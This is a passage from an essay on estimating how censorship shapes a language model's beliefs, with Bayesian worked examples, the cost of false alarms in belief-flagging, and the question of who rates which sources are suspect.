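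4. Set a prior without using the suspect newspapers. Suppose that elsewhere, when police break up a march, nobody is injured 60% of the time. Move the belief back towards this figure as far as the doubts about the newspapers justify, then add the independent evidence.

The fourth step takes some arithmetic. Suppose free newspapers would report no injuries 90% of the time if there were none, and 5% of the time if there were some. Dictated newspapers would do so 90% of the time in either case. Before taking the agency into account, the probability that nobody was injured is

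$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times (0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.9)} \approx 0.65$$

Suppose also that the agency would report injuries 50% of the time if there were some and 5% of the time if there were none. A report of injuries is then 10 times as likely if there were injuries as if there were none.

| Evidence considered | Probability that nobody was injured |
|---|---|
| None, only the prior | 60% |
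| The newspapers, if they were certainly free | 96% |
| The newspapers, if the government probably dictated them | 65% |
| The newspapers and the agency | 16% |
| The same, with the agency's report wrongly counted three times | 0.2% |

Distrusting the newspapers lowers the belief from 96% almost to the prior. It can't lower it below the prior, just as silence under censorship can't raise belief in a rumour above its prior. Only the agency's report makes injuries more likely than not.

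All the inputs are guesses, so it helps to vary them. If the chance of dictated coverage were 50% instead of 80%, the figure before the agency's report would be 74%; at 95%, it would be 61%. In each case the twelve newspapers add little to the prior.

A model could follow these steps in writing, using a search tool for the third. Asking models to rate a source before using it helped a little in Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests, so making the steps explicit may also help. The procedure as a whole is untested, and a model trained on Marovian text might fail at the first step by answering that the press is free.

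### The cost of false alarms

Nobody can work through these steps for every belief a model holds, so a developer would want an automatic way to flag the ones worth checking. Suppose censorship has shaped 50 of a model's 1,000 beliefs, and the method flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It would flag 135 beliefs, 40 correctly and 95 incorrectly, and miss 10 that censorship had shaped.

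So seven flags in ten are wrong, even though the error rates seem acceptable. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking the false alarms takes almost 16 hours. Users who see unchecked flags may learn to ignore them.

| Version of the flag | Flags raised | Flags that are right | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| Catches all 50 censored beliefs | 145 | 50 | 34% |
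| Wrongly marks 1% of the rest instead of 10% | about 50 | 40 | 81% |
| Used where censorship has shaped 300 of 1,000 beliefs | 310 | 240 | 77% |

Catching more of the censored beliefs hardly improves the flags' accuracy. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does using the flag only where censorship is common. This is another reason to ask first who could have suppressed the opposite view, since doing so rules out beliefs about things like the boiling point of water before they can be wrongly flagged.

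Running a second test on the 135 flagged beliefs could also help. With the same error rates, it would keep 32 of the right flags and about 10 of the wrong ones, provided the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both tests react to official-sounding prose, they would raise most of their false alarms on the same beliefs.

The worst false alarms come from a model that treats every gap in coverage as evidence of suppression. It would flag all 1,000 beliefs, and only 5% of the flags would be correct. It would also be as hard to correct as the Pizzagate believers, because it could treat any denial as part of the cover-up. To guard against this, an auditor can have the model state in advance what would count as evidence against suppression. For the Lantern March, that might be a newspaper that printed a marcher's complaint, or equally thin coverage of a harmless procession the same week.

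Treating everything a controlled outlet prints as false is a similar mistake. Marovia's newspapers have little reason to lie about tomorrow's weather. They are more believable than usual when they report something that embarrasses the government, such as a policeman's conviction for beating a marcher, because the government would have preferred to leave it out. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that rating whole sources has this weakness because credibility depends on the claim as well as on who makes it.

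### Who decides which sources are suspect?

Each of these methods depends on someone's judgment about which sources to doubt, and those judgments change. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US agency behind Radio Free Asia as controlled. That decision changed the label on 58.3% of the American state media pages in Li and colleagues' English data, although the articles themselves had not changed.

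Ratings also reflect where the raters come from. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, used scores from the website Media Bias/Fact Check but describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats them as one professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that other researchers had built from several rating systems, which broadly agree. Combining ratings reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks but can't remove a bias they all share.

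A government that regulates a chatbot could even use flags for censorship by ordering the developer to mark foreign reports as doubtful and the government's own reports as verified. Users could still read the foreign reports, but with a warning that looked like a technical measurement.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording each document's source separately from any rating of that source. Gao and colleagues found that their labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and scrambled codes could do this in place of real addresses. A developer could therefore record where every document came from without deciding whom to trust. Auditors with different politics could then apply their own ratings to the same record and publish lists of the beliefs they would flag. Users could compare the lists to see which flags depended on the rater.
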